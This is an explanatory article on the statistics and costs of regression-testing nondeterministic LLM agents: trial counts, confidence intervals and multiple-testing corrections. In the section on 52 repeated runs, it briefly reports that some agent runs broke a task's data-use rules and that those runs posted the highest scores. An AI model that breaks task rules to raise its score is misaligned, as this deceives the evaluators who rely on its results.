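# What it costs to test LLM agents repeatedly before each release

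## Why does an LLM agent have to be tested more than once?

Regression testing means running a fixed set of tests after every change to a program to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. For most software, one run per change is enough, because the same code gives the same output for the same input. An LLM agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until it finishes a task. The same agent can pass a test and fail it a minute later even though nobody has changed anything, so one run is a single sample from a distribution of possible outcomes. A team that wants to know how often its agent succeeds has to run the test many times and pay for each run.

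Conventional software has a mild version of this problem in "flaky" tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on unchanged code. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) compares agent tests to flaky tests. Engineers usually treat a flaky test as a defect and repair it, but repairing an agent test won't remove the agent's variation, which is part of the product that customers use.

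### The parts of a release test

A company might, for example, write 50 test cases for a customer-support agent that can look up orders, issue refunds and hand a case to a human. Each test case, or *scenario*, consists of an input (a customer's message), an environment (the tools and a copy of the order database) and a rule for judging the result (say, the database shows a refund of no more than $100 and a closed ticket). The 50 scenarios make up the *suite*. That is a modest number, since Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures.

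A *trial*, or run, is one complete, independent execution of the agent on one scenario. Its *trace* is the record of the agent's steps, tool calls and outputs. Each scenario has a *pass rate* p, the probability that a trial succeeds. Nobody can observe p directly, so the team estimates it by the share of trials that pass.

When an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions or swaps in a newer model, the version already in use is the *baseline* and the new version is the *candidate*. A *regression* is a fall in pass rate from the baseline to the candidate. The suite runs inside the *release pipeline* (continuous integration and delivery, or CI/CD), which automatically builds, tests and ships each change. The pipeline ends with a *release gate*, the rule that lets the change through, blocks it or sends it to a person.

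A release gate carried over from ordinary software would require every scenario to pass. If each of the 50 scenarios has a 95% pass rate and the trials are independent, the chance that all 50 pass in one run is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8%. The gate would therefore block an unchanged agent about 92% of the time. With a 99% pass rate per scenario, it would still block the agent about 40% of the time.

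A single trial can just as easily pass a version that has gotten worse. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), which presents a testing framework for agents, opens with a support agent that routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday but only 71% by Wednesday, after the model's provider has silently updated it. If the pass rate of a single scenario fell by the same amount, one trial of the worse version would still pass 71% of the time, and the gate would then let that version through.

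### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the *temperature*, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. The software that runs the model then draws the next token at random from this distribution.

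*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy example that fits the support agent well. The agent has four possible next moves, with scores of 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating to a human, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so the agent does something other than its most likely action in more than a third of runs. Halving the temperature raises the most likely action's probability to 87%, but an agent makes many choices per task. With ten choices in a row at 87%, it would take the most likely action every time in only about a quarter of runs.

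In a chatbot, most of this variation affects only the wording, but other software parses an agent's text into actions, so a few different tokens can change what the agent does. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that queries a database for customers marked "active" in one run, and for those marked "active" or "pending" in another. The two queries return different rows, which go into the model's context, and the model conditions every later token on them. The variation therefore grows from token to token within each reply and from action to action across the task.

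*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of a coding agent that had to add a method to Django, a Python web framework. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. They split at the 94th, where one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

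Many differences between runs do no harm, since two runs can search an order database differently and still end in the same correct refund. But in a long task, these differences have more chances to change the result. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), by Shi, Li and colleagues, tests agents on office work in real business applications. On average, Claude Opus 4.7 took 175 steps per task and GPT-5.5 took 200.

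An agent's results can also vary because databases and web pages change, or because a tool that responded quickly yesterday times out today. A team can control much of this variation by giving the agent recorded tool results or a fresh copy of the environment. Shi and colleagues, for example, restore every application to a fixed starting state before each run.

An agent's results also depend on the infrastructure used to run the test. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested the same model on the same command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits on computing resources. The agent's success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strictest one. Under tight limits, the system killed some runs because of brief spikes in memory use, and generous limits allowed resource-heavy approaches that could not otherwise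 have worked. A careful team can close this gap between settings, and Terminal-Bench has since recalibrated its resource limits using Anthropic's method. Fluctuations in the model service are harder for outside teams to fix. Anthropic also saw pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because response times change with traffic, though it did not measure the effect.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the variation

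At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. This method, known as greedy decoding, often still isn't reproducible because of how computers do arithmetic. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) counts regression suites among the tools that rely on greedy decoding to be reproducible.

Computers store fractional numbers to limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, a computer evaluates (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but evaluates (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 as 0.1. A language model performs a huge number of such sums. To save time, a model server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the way its GPU routines ("kernels") split up the sums depends on the batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how the resulting small differences carry over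 from layer to layer and from token to token. When two tokens are nearly tied for the top score, a difference in the last digit is enough to change which one ranks first.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes the randomness in ordinary text generation to changes in server load, which sets the batch size. Other users' requests can therefore make one user's results vary unpredictably. The paper rejects the popular explanation that the randomness comes from the unpredictable order in which a GPU's parallel cores finish their work. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data 1,000 times on a GPU gave results that were identical down to the last bit.

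To measure the effect, the company asked a large open-weight model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

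The numerical part of the problem has a solution, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that model-serving software has begun to adopt it. The solution makes the model slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two versions. It also helps only those who run their own model server or whose provider offers it. Customers of a hosted model do not choose its kernels, and on some current models they cannot choose the temperature either. According to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool that routes requests to many providers, Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature other than the default. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports the sampling settings.

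Even with perfect repeatability, a team learns little about an agent's pass rate from a single run. Being able to replay a run does help in finding a bug, and Hydari and Iqbal recommend fixed settings for that purpose. But any edit to the agent's instructions changes the model's input and can send the agent down a different path, so if the baseline passes and the candidate fails, the difference may be due only to the path each happened to take. Customers also never phrase a complaint in exactly the words of the test. And an agent at temperature 0 may perform differently from the one the company ships. One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran solved 31.4% of its tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0. Across their 60,000 runs, the spread between repetitions was no smaller at 0.

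### One task, 52 times over

*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) examines how much the results of identical runs can differ, repeating one task far more often than most evaluations do. The agent receives a working program that predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and edits the code to improve the predictions. The score is the AUC, the chance that the finished model ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights that no agent sees. Guessing would score 0.5, and the starting program scores 0.7148.

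The main experiment combined two open-weight models with three *harnesses*, the programs that run the loop around a model and give it its tools. Each of the six pairings did the task 52 times. All runs used the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. The means and standard deviations below exclude runs that broke the task's rules on data use.

| Harness and model | Mean AUC | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that broke the data rules |
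|---|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7361 | 0.0104 | 0 of 52 |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7379 | 0.0112 | 5 of 52 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.7400 | 0.0097 | 1 of 52 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7403 | 0.0096 | 0 of 52 |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7441 | 0.0109 | 3 of 52 |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0.7456 | 0.0125 | 1 of 52 |

The best and worst pairings differ by 0.0095 on average, and the median pairing's standard deviation across its own runs is 0.0107, so a score depends about as much on the run as on the system. Scoring noise explains almost none of the variation between runs, since its standard error is about 0.0005. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two harnesses on the same model by the average of three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28 to 44% of all possible draws, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

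The last column is closer to a release check, because a run either keeps the rules or breaks them. Hermes on GLM-5.3 Flash kept them in 47 of 52 runs, a pass rate of about 90%. A single trial of that pairing would most likely have shown no problem, and three trials would all have passed about 74% of the time. Scores alone would not have revealed the problem either, because the seven highest scores among all 312 runs came from runs that broke the rules.

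These results come from a single task, and the effects may well differ in size for a support agent with short, easy scenarios. The models also ran on a hosted service that the researchers could not hold constant, so the spread in results includes the effects of any changes to the service during testing. Including those effects seems right for a company that rents its model the same way.

### The cost equation

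If one trial is not enough, the price of a check is a simple product:

C = m × n × c

Here m is the number of scenarios, n is the number of trials per scenario, and c is the average cost of one run, including the model's tokens, the judging of the result and the test environment. For the support agent, one pass through the suite takes 50 runs, and 20 trials of each scenario take 1,000. We use an average for c because identical runs differ in cost as well as outcome. In a smaller experiment by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, three runs of Hermes on the same model and task cost $0.24, $0.47 and $1.09 at list prices.

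Bhardwaj sets m at 50, n at 100 and c at $5 to $15 for a complex agent on a frontier model, which puts the cost of checking a release once at $25,000 to $75,000. If that is typical, a team that ships several times a day cannot afford to test this way. Whether it is typical depends on how many trials each scenario needs, how many scenarios the suite needs, and how much each run costs.

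## How many trials does one scenario need?

The number of trials depends on how small a fall in pass rate the team wants to catch and how often it can tolerate a wrong verdict. The *false-alarm rate*, α, is the probability that the test reports a regression when the pass rate has not fallen. The probability that it misses a real regression is β, and the probability that it catches one, 1 − β, is the test's *power*. A large fall is easier to catch than a small one, so a figure for power is meaningful only when the size of the fall, δ, is also given.

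AgentAssay's estimate uses an α of 5%, a power of 90% and a δ of 10 percentage points. With these settings, a test of one scenario blocks an unchanged agent one time in 20 and misses a 10-point drop in performance one time in 10.

Teams have to choose δ themselves, because it can't be determined by statistics. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends using the smallest change that would alter the engineering decision, and writing it down before any results arrive. If a company would still ship a support agent whose pass rate had slipped from 90% to 87%, it has no reason to pay for a test that can detect a 3-point fall. Teams that skip this step tend to read meaning into any difference they see. In one of Jarmak's evaluations, one setup led another by 0.054, mostly because of a single task where it led by 0.300. After three runs of each setup, the overall lead had shrunk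 to 0.0035 and the two were level on that task.

### Testing against a fixed threshold

Suppose the company wants its agent to complete a refund scenario at least 90% of the time, and wants to know whether a candidate falls short. It has to run only the candidate, because the 90% target is fixed.

In n independent trials of an agent with pass rate p, the observed share of passes varies around p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 100 trials at 90%, that is 3 points. The test blocks the candidate if the observed share is below some cutoff, and two requirements determine where the cutoff goes:

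- To keep false alarms at α, the cutoff must be z₁₋α standard errors below the required rate p₀. The value of z comes from the normal (bell-shaped) distribution and is 1.645 for an α of 5%.
- To catch a fall to p₁ with power 1 − β, the same cutoff must be z₁₋β standard errors above p₁. For a power of 90%, z is 1.282.

Both hold when the two distances add up to the gap between p₀ and p₁, which is δ:

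δ = z₁₋α√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) + z₁₋β√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

Solving for n gives the number of trials:

n = (z₁₋α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₁₋β√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / δ²

For a fall from 90% to 80%, this is (1.645 × 0.3 + 1.282 × 0.4)² / 0.01, or about 102 trials. *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, works through the same numbers for a production line whose defect rate might rise from 10% to 20%, and also arrives at 102. *The POWER Procedure*, part of the documentation for the statistics package SAS, has the same formula.

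The gate would block the candidate if 16 or more of the 102 trials failed. The exact binomial probabilities are close to the targets. An agent still at 90% would be blocked about 4.7% of the time, and one that has dropped to 80% would be blocked about 89% of the time. The power is slightly low because the formula approximates a whole-number count with a smooth curve. NIST's correction for this adds 1/δ trials, bringing the total to 112.

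### Testing against a measured baseline

A regression test usually has no fixed number to aim at. The team knows the pass rate of the version in use only from trials of that version, so the baseline has a sampling error of its own. The variances of the two estimates add up, and the formula for equal numbers of trials becomes:

n per version = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × (p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / δ²

For the same fall from 90% to 80%, this gives 8.56 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 215 trials of each version. If the team runs both versions afresh, a single scenario takes about 430 runs, more than four times as many as the test against a fixed threshold.

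The table gives the number of trials needed to detect drops of different sizes from a 90% pass rate, with α at 5% and power at 90%.

| Pass rate falls from 90% to | Trials against a fixed threshold | Trials per version against a measured baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 65 |
| 80% | 102 | 215 |
| 85% | 362 | 746 |
| 88% | 2,070 | 4,188 |
| 89% | 8,001 | 16,092 |

Because δ is squared in the denominator, detecting a drop half as large takes roughly four times as many trials. The size of the drop a team wants to detect therefore affects the cost more than any other choice in the design of the test. Large drops take fairly few trials to detect. For the ticket-routing agent in AgentAssay's opening example, which dropped from 93% to 71%, a team would need about 48 trials per version. Catching every 2-point drop in a single scenario takes thousands of trials.

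The same law holds for scores on a whole benchmark. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point difference between two coding agents with 80% power takes about 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes about 36. These numbers are much smaller than the ones in the table because each run covers the entire benchmark, and averaging over many tasks removes much of the noise.

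Relaxing the error rates saves fewer trials. With 80% power instead of 90%, the 10-point test against a measured baseline takes 155 trials per version, and also raising α to 10% reduces that to 113. The test then misses one real regression in five and raises a false alarm one time in ten. A suite of many scenarios needs a stricter α for each one, and lowering α to 1% at 90% power increases the number to 326 trials per version.

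The number of trials also depends on the starting pass rate, since p(1 − p) is largest at 50%. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% takes about 420 trials per version, while detecting one from 99% to 89% takes only about 93. But a team with a 99% reliable agent would probably want to detect a smaller fall, because at 89% the agent fails eleven times as often. Detecting a fall to 97%, which triples the failure rate, takes about 835 trials per version.

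### Where AgentAssay's 100 trials come from

Bhardwaj says that detecting a 10-point regression takes about 100 trials per scenario and credits the number to the first equation in the paper:

n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

At a pass rate of 90%, with z values of 1.960 and 1.282, the equation gives 10.51 × 0.18 / 0.01, or about 190, not 100. The paper's sixth equation, which is meant specifically for regressions and is the measured-baseline formula above, gives 215. A worked example with the same error rates, a threshold of 90% and a 10-point fall gives 109, which is also attributed to the first equation.

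The confusion most likely comes from the factor of 2. It belongs in a comparison of two versions, where both rates are estimates, but Bhardwaj presents the equation as a test of one version against a threshold. Without the factor, the equation gives 95, close to the 102 from the standard threshold formula.

About 100 trials is right for checking a candidate against a fixed 90% requirement, but too few for detecting a regression, which is the subject of AgentAssay's title. That would take about twice as many new runs with stored baseline results, and more than four times as many with fresh runs of both versions. The cost would rise by the same factors if the number of scenarios and the price per run stayed the same.

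### Reusing the baseline's runs

The baseline was usually a candidate not long ago, so the team may already have results from its 215 trials. Reusing them cuts the new runs per scenario from 430 to 215. If the team keeps adding baseline trials, the baseline's error shrinks and the number of trials the candidate needs approaches the 102 of the fixed-threshold test.

One drawback of reusing a stored baseline is that its sampling error affects every later comparison. With 215 trials and a true success rate of 90%, the baseline's standard error is about 2 points. If the stored runs scored 92% by chance, each new candidate would look 2 points worse against the baseline than it really is, and running more trials of the candidate would not correct this.

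A worse problem is that the provider may change the model after the team has stored its baseline runs. The comparison then mixes the provider's change with the team's own. The candidate may fail because of a model update that would have hurt the old version just as much, or an improved model may offset the harm from a bad prompt, so that the team misses it.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this might happen. The researchers sent the single letter "x" to 189 model endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary around a stable average as long as the model and its software stay the same, so a lasting shift in the average suggests a change. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes arrive at random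 at that rate, a month-old baseline has about a 7% chance of being out of date, and a three-month-old one about 19%.

The risk varied a lot by provider. The method detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while those of Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, averaged 2.2 changes a year. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so published weights do not guarantee a stable service. The method flags only large shifts and may have missed smaller ones. However, a shift in the first token's probabilities does not necessarily affect whether an agent issues the right refund. None of the providers the researchers contacted confirmed the details of a change, but Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

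A dated model name doesn't guarantee that the system behind it stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent OpenAI's models the same prompt with the same settings over two months and logged the identifier that OpenAI returns for the system configuration behind each reply. Each of the four dated versions they tested returned between 37 and 163 different identifiers. This is compatible with no changes having been detected at OpenAI, since a provider can rotate requests among many server setups without shifting the average output. An agent's pass rate may therefore stay the same even though the setup varies.

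There is some evidence that behavior drifts too. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) tests whether resellers of model access provide the reasoning effort that customers pay for. It checked three models on four dates, about two weeks apart, with an identical setup, yet the accuracy gap between two effort settings changed from date to date. The paper's solution is to send both requests of a pair at the same time, so that the state of the service affects both equally.

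A release test can do the same by alternating runs of the baseline and the candidate, which takes the full 430 runs per scenario. Reusing the stored baseline runs takes fewer, but the endpoint must then be monitored and the baseline rerun if a change is detected. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that their hourly check costs $0.14 per endpoint per year at GPT-4.1 prices. However, it only works if the provider returns token probabilities, as 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter did. Repeating a few baseline trials is a weaker safeguard, because thirty trials would reliably detect only a drop of about 20 points or more.

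### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A gate that blocks only statistically significant regressions lets more candidates through when it has less data. With five trials per version, almost no difference is statistically significant, so the gate would pass nearly every candidate, even though, as Jarmak writes, "Insufficient resolution is not evidence that the systems are equal."

One way to deal with this is to compute a confidence interval for the pass rate and allow three verdicts. AgentAssay uses the Wilson interval. If p̂ is the observed share of passes, its two ends are:

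(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The Wilson interval contains every true pass rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the true rate. The more familiar interval, p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is unreliable near 0% and 100%, and good agents usually pass close to 100% of trials. For 48 passes in 50 trials, it runs up to 101%, and for 50 in 50 it has zero width, as though 50 passes proved that the agent never fails. The Wilson interval for 48 in 50 runs from 86.5% to 98.9%. NIST's *Confidence intervals* recommends Wilson's method for almost any sample size and pass rate, and an exact binomial calculation when failures are very few.

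The verdict is a pass if the whole interval is at or above the threshold, a fail if the whole interval is below it, and inconclusive if the threshold is inside the interval. Bhardwaj gives the example of an agent that has to reach 85% and passes 90% of its trials:

| Trials | Passes | 95% Wilson interval | Verdict at a threshold of 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
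| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

Even 200 trials are barely enough. With 179 passes instead of 180, the interval would start at 84.5% and the verdict would again be inconclusive. An agent whose true pass rate is 90% gets 180 or more passes out of 200 only about 56% of the time. For a 90% chance of a pass verdict, the team would need about 471 trials. Showing that an agent is above a threshold takes many trials when its true pass rate is only slightly higher, so a team can save a lot of money by setting the threshold well below the pass rate it expects.

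A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the pass rate. If 18 of 20 trial runs pass, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, using the same interval. This uncertainty affects planning because the sample-size formulas need a guess at the starting rate. If the rate turned out to be 80% rather than 90%, detecting a 10-point fall would take 317 trials per version instead of 215.

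Bhardwaj uses a related rule for regressions. A version fails if the difference is statistically significant and the observed drop is at least δ. It passes only if the difference is not significant and the test had enough power. Any other result is inconclusive. The power requirement prevents a version from passing just because the sample was tiny, but requiring an observed drop of at least δ lowers the detection rate below the promised 90%. When the true drop is exactly 10 points, the observed drop will be smaller than that about half the time by chance. With 215 trials per version, a drop becomes significant at about 5.6 points, so the rule would return a fail about 50% of the time, inconclusive about 40% and a pass about 10%. The sample sizes above have their stated power only if the gate blocks every significant drop.

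A gate that treats inconclusive results as passes would let through half of all 10-point regressions under Bhardwaj's rule. Sending inconclusive results to a person takes staff time. Running more trials until the answer is clear costs money and requires a sequential test, because checking an ordinary test repeatedly raises the false-alarm rate.

### Counting runs without a failure

For some behaviors, a company wants a very low failure rate, regardless of how often the previous version failed. For example, the support agent should never refund more than $100. The natural test is to run the scenario many times and require zero failures.

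If the true pass rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is pⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is higher than p, the team needs enough runs to bring that chance down to 5%. Setting pⁿ = α and solving for n gives:

n = ln α / ln p

| Pass rate to show | Clean runs at 95% confidence | Runs if one failure is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
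| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Dividing 3 by the tolerable failure rate gives the approximate number of runs needed, which is 300 for 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. This "rule of three" dates to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same mathematics to safety tests, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful behavior. Under the rule, the number of runs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − p), which is slower than in the regression tests, where it grows with the square of that quantity. Each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, still multiplies the cost by ten.

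The 29 clean runs for 90% are far fewer than 102 or 215, but they protect the company only against shipping a bad agent and will often reject a good one. An agent with a true pass rate of 95% would get through 29 runs without a failure only about 23% of the time. Under the 99% requirement, an agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time has about a 22% chance of 299 clean runs, even though it comfortably beats the requirement. To have a 90% chance of 299 clean runs, an agent would have to fail no more than about once in 2,800 runs.

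A clean record is also weaker evidence of how good an agent is than it might seem. Kaur compares the probability of the same clean record under two failure rates, one twice the other. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean trials double the odds in favor of the lower rate, and 458 multiply them by ten. By the same arithmetic, a clean record over the standard 299 runs multiplies them by about 4.5. The evidence is weaker still for rare failures. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 clean trials multiply the odds by only 1.3.

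### When trials are not independent

All of these numbers assume that trials are independent and have the same pass rate. Ordinary problems can break this assumption. One run may leave a half-finished refund in the order database that interferes with the next run. A cache may return the same stored answer to several runs. Slow responses from the model provider may cause a whole batch to time out.

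Suppose the load on a tool varies from day to day, so an agent that uses it passes every time on half the days and 80% of the time on the other half. Its overall pass rate is 90%. But 215 trials on a bad day will give a result near 80%, and another thousand that day will make the team more confident in the wrong number. If the baseline ran on a good day and the candidate runs on a bad one, an unchanged agent will appear to have gotten about 20 points worse.

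*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes a check for this kind of link between runs. The team splits its trials into groups of k and counts how many groups passed every trial. If the trials are independent, the share of such groups should be close to the overall pass rate raised to the power k. For the agent with good and bad days, about 55% of groups of ten same-day runs would pass every trial, compared with 35% if the trials were independent and had a 90% pass rate. A gap that large is a reason to find the cause before trusting the sample size. The check works only if the trials include both kinds of day, because trials from a single bad day would look independent.

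*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested whether one failure made another more likely soon afterwards in a large set of retail and financial tasks. The effect was small. The largest correlation between one run and the next was 0.055, and in the worst of 19 cases the confidence intervals were about 7% too narrow. Correcting for that would take about 15% more trials, or 247 instead of 215.

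That is reassuring for runs within one session, but the experiment took about four hours on a single day, so it could not detect differences between days. It also ran one setup after another instead of alternating them. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this a design weakness and would mix the runs in a repeat of the study, because a change at the provider halfway through could look like a difference between the setups. For a release test, a clean environment for every trial removes the links between trials that the team itself creates. Alternating the two versions protects the comparison from most other links. Spreading the runs over several days gives a better estimate of the pass rate customers will see, but it delays the release.

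## How does the total grow with the number of scenarios?

Checking 50 scenarios for a 10-point fall can take about 200 runs per version or more than 20,000, depending on what the release gate must guarantee. If the team wants a verdict on every scenario, each one needs its own full set of trials, so the total is the number of scenarios multiplied by the trials per scenario (m × n). If the team only wants to know whether the agent has gotten worse on average, trials of different scenarios all count toward the same estimate, and a larger suite doesn't have to mean more runs.

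### One average or fifty verdicts

Suppose the support agent passes each of its 50 scenarios 90% of the time. Detecting a 10-point fall in the suite's average takes 215 trials per version, the same as for a single scenario, so each scenario needs only four or five trials. Detecting a 10-point fall in any individual scenario takes 215 trials of every scenario, or 10,750 per version. Correcting for running 50 statistical tests at once would increase that total.

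The figure of 215 is a little too high when scenarios differ in difficulty. If 40 of them pass 97.5% of the time and the other 10 pass 60% of the time, the average is still 90%. But the easy scenarios' results hardly vary from run to run, so the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.0675 instead of 0.09. A team that runs every scenario the same number of times can then estimate the average just as precisely with a quarter fewer runs.

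Testing only the average takes fewer runs, but it can miss a large drop in one scenario. If one of the 50 scenarios falls from 90% to 40% and the rest stay the same, the average falls by only one percentage point. That scenario might be the one where a customer pushes for a refund above the $100 limit. With 215 runs per version, the pooled test would flag the change about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for an unchanged agent. To detect the drop 90% of the time, the pooled test would need about 16,000 runs per version, while a test of the broken scenario by itself would need about 12.

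Gains can also cancel losses. A candidate that does 20 points better on five scenarios and 20 points worse on five others has the same average as before. Jarmak advises keeping each task's results, since small gains on most tasks and a few large reversals can produce the same overall difference.

A pooled test therefore works reasonably well for a change that is likely to affect every scenario, such as a new model, but poorly for a new line in the refund instructions, which may break only two of the 50 scenarios.

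### Fifty chances of a false alarm

With 50 separate tests and α at 5%, an unchanged agent sets off 2.5 false alarms per check on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Bhardwaj defines a suite as failing if any scenario fails, so without a correction the gate would block an unchanged agent 92% of the time. A gate that runs each scenario once and requires every run to pass would block it equally often if every pass rate were 95%, and would use 50 runs instead of 10,750.

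The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides α by the number of tests. Each of the 50 scenarios gets an α of 0.1%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole suite to at most 5%. The value of z rises from 1.645 to 3.090, and the number of trials per version becomes:

n = (3.090 + 1.282)² × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.1² ≈ 478

This is 2.2 times the 215 trials needed without the correction. A team that uses the stricter cutoff but still runs 215 trials would catch a 10-point fall in a given scenario only about 44% of the time.

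The table shows how the total grows when each scenario has to have 90% power against a fall from 90% to 80%.

| Scenarios | α for each test | Trials per scenario, per version | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 215 | 215 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 372 | 3,720 |
| 50 | 0.1% | 478 | 23,900 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 523 | 52,300 |
| 500 | 0.01% | 626 | 313,000 |

The number of runs grows slightly faster than the number of scenarios. Going from 50 to 100 scenarios multiplies the runs by about 2.2. Larger drops take far fewer runs to detect. With the same correction, finding any scenario that has dropped from 90% to 40% takes about 26 trials of each of the 50 scenarios, or 1,300 runs per version.

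Bhardwaj prescribes a correction for multiple tests, but the $25,000 to $75,000 estimate doesn't include it. With the estimate's 100 trials per scenario and a stored baseline of the same size, a corrected test would catch a 10-point fall in a given scenario about 14% of the time. Detecting that fall reliably takes 23,900 new runs if the stored baseline is equally large, or 47,800 if both versions are run afresh. Testing against a fixed 90% requirement is easier, but with the correction it still needs about 208 trials per scenario, or 10,400 runs for 50 scenarios.

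Bhardwaj names Holm's variant of the Bonferroni correction. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026), a paper on disagreement between human annotators, describes how it works.

 

To apply Holm's method, the team sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest, where a p-value is the probability of a drop at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. It compares the smallest with α/50, the next with α/49 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its cutoff. Holm's method finds more of the regressed scenarios than Bonferroni does, with the same protection against false alarms. But it doesn't lower the cost of a release gate, because one failed scenario blocks the release and Holm's first step is the same as Bonferroni's.

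The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can help a gate when several scenarios get worse together. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported regressions by comparing the k-th smallest p-value with k × α/50. Ten scenarios with p-values just under 1% would trigger a block, whereas Bonferroni would require at least one at 0.1% or below. When the agent hasn't changed, every alarm is false, so with independent tests the gate still blocks it no more than 5% of the time.

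The company could also sort its 50 scenarios into five groups of ten, such as refunds and order lookups, and test each group's average at an α of 1%, as a middle option between testing one overall average and testing every scenario separately. This takes 326 runs per version for each group, or 1,630 per version in all, and has 90% power to detect a 10-point fall in any group's average. If a single scenario drops from 90% to 40%, its group's average falls by 5 points, and the test would catch that about 40% of the time.

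### More scenarios or more trials of each?

The calculations so far treat the 50 scenarios as the only ones that matter. Usually they stand in for thousands of different requests that customers might make, and a different set of 50 would have given a different average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates this source of error from the variation between runs. In the notation used here, the variance of a suite's average is:

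Var = σ²between / m + σ²within / (m × n)

σ²between is the variance of the true pass rates across scenarios, which is large when some are easy and others hard. σ²within is the mean of p(1 − p), the variation between runs of the same scenario. For results that are simply pass or fail, the two add up to the overall pass rate times the overall failure rate.

In the suite with 40 easy scenarios and 10 hard ones, σ²between is 0.0225 and σ²within is 0.0675. If the team drew more scenarios from the same mix, the standard errors would be:

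| Scenarios × trials | Runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 1 | 50 | 4.2 points |
| 50 × 5 | 250 | 2.7 points |
| 50 × 20 | 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| 250 × 1 | 250 | 1.9 points |

Running 250 scenarios once each gives a better estimate than running 50 scenarios 20 times each, at a quarter of the cost. Even unlimited trials of the 50 scenarios would leave an error of 2.1 points, because repetition shrinks only the second term. If the total number of runs is fixed, the second term stays the same however the team divides them, so only adding scenarios reduces the error.

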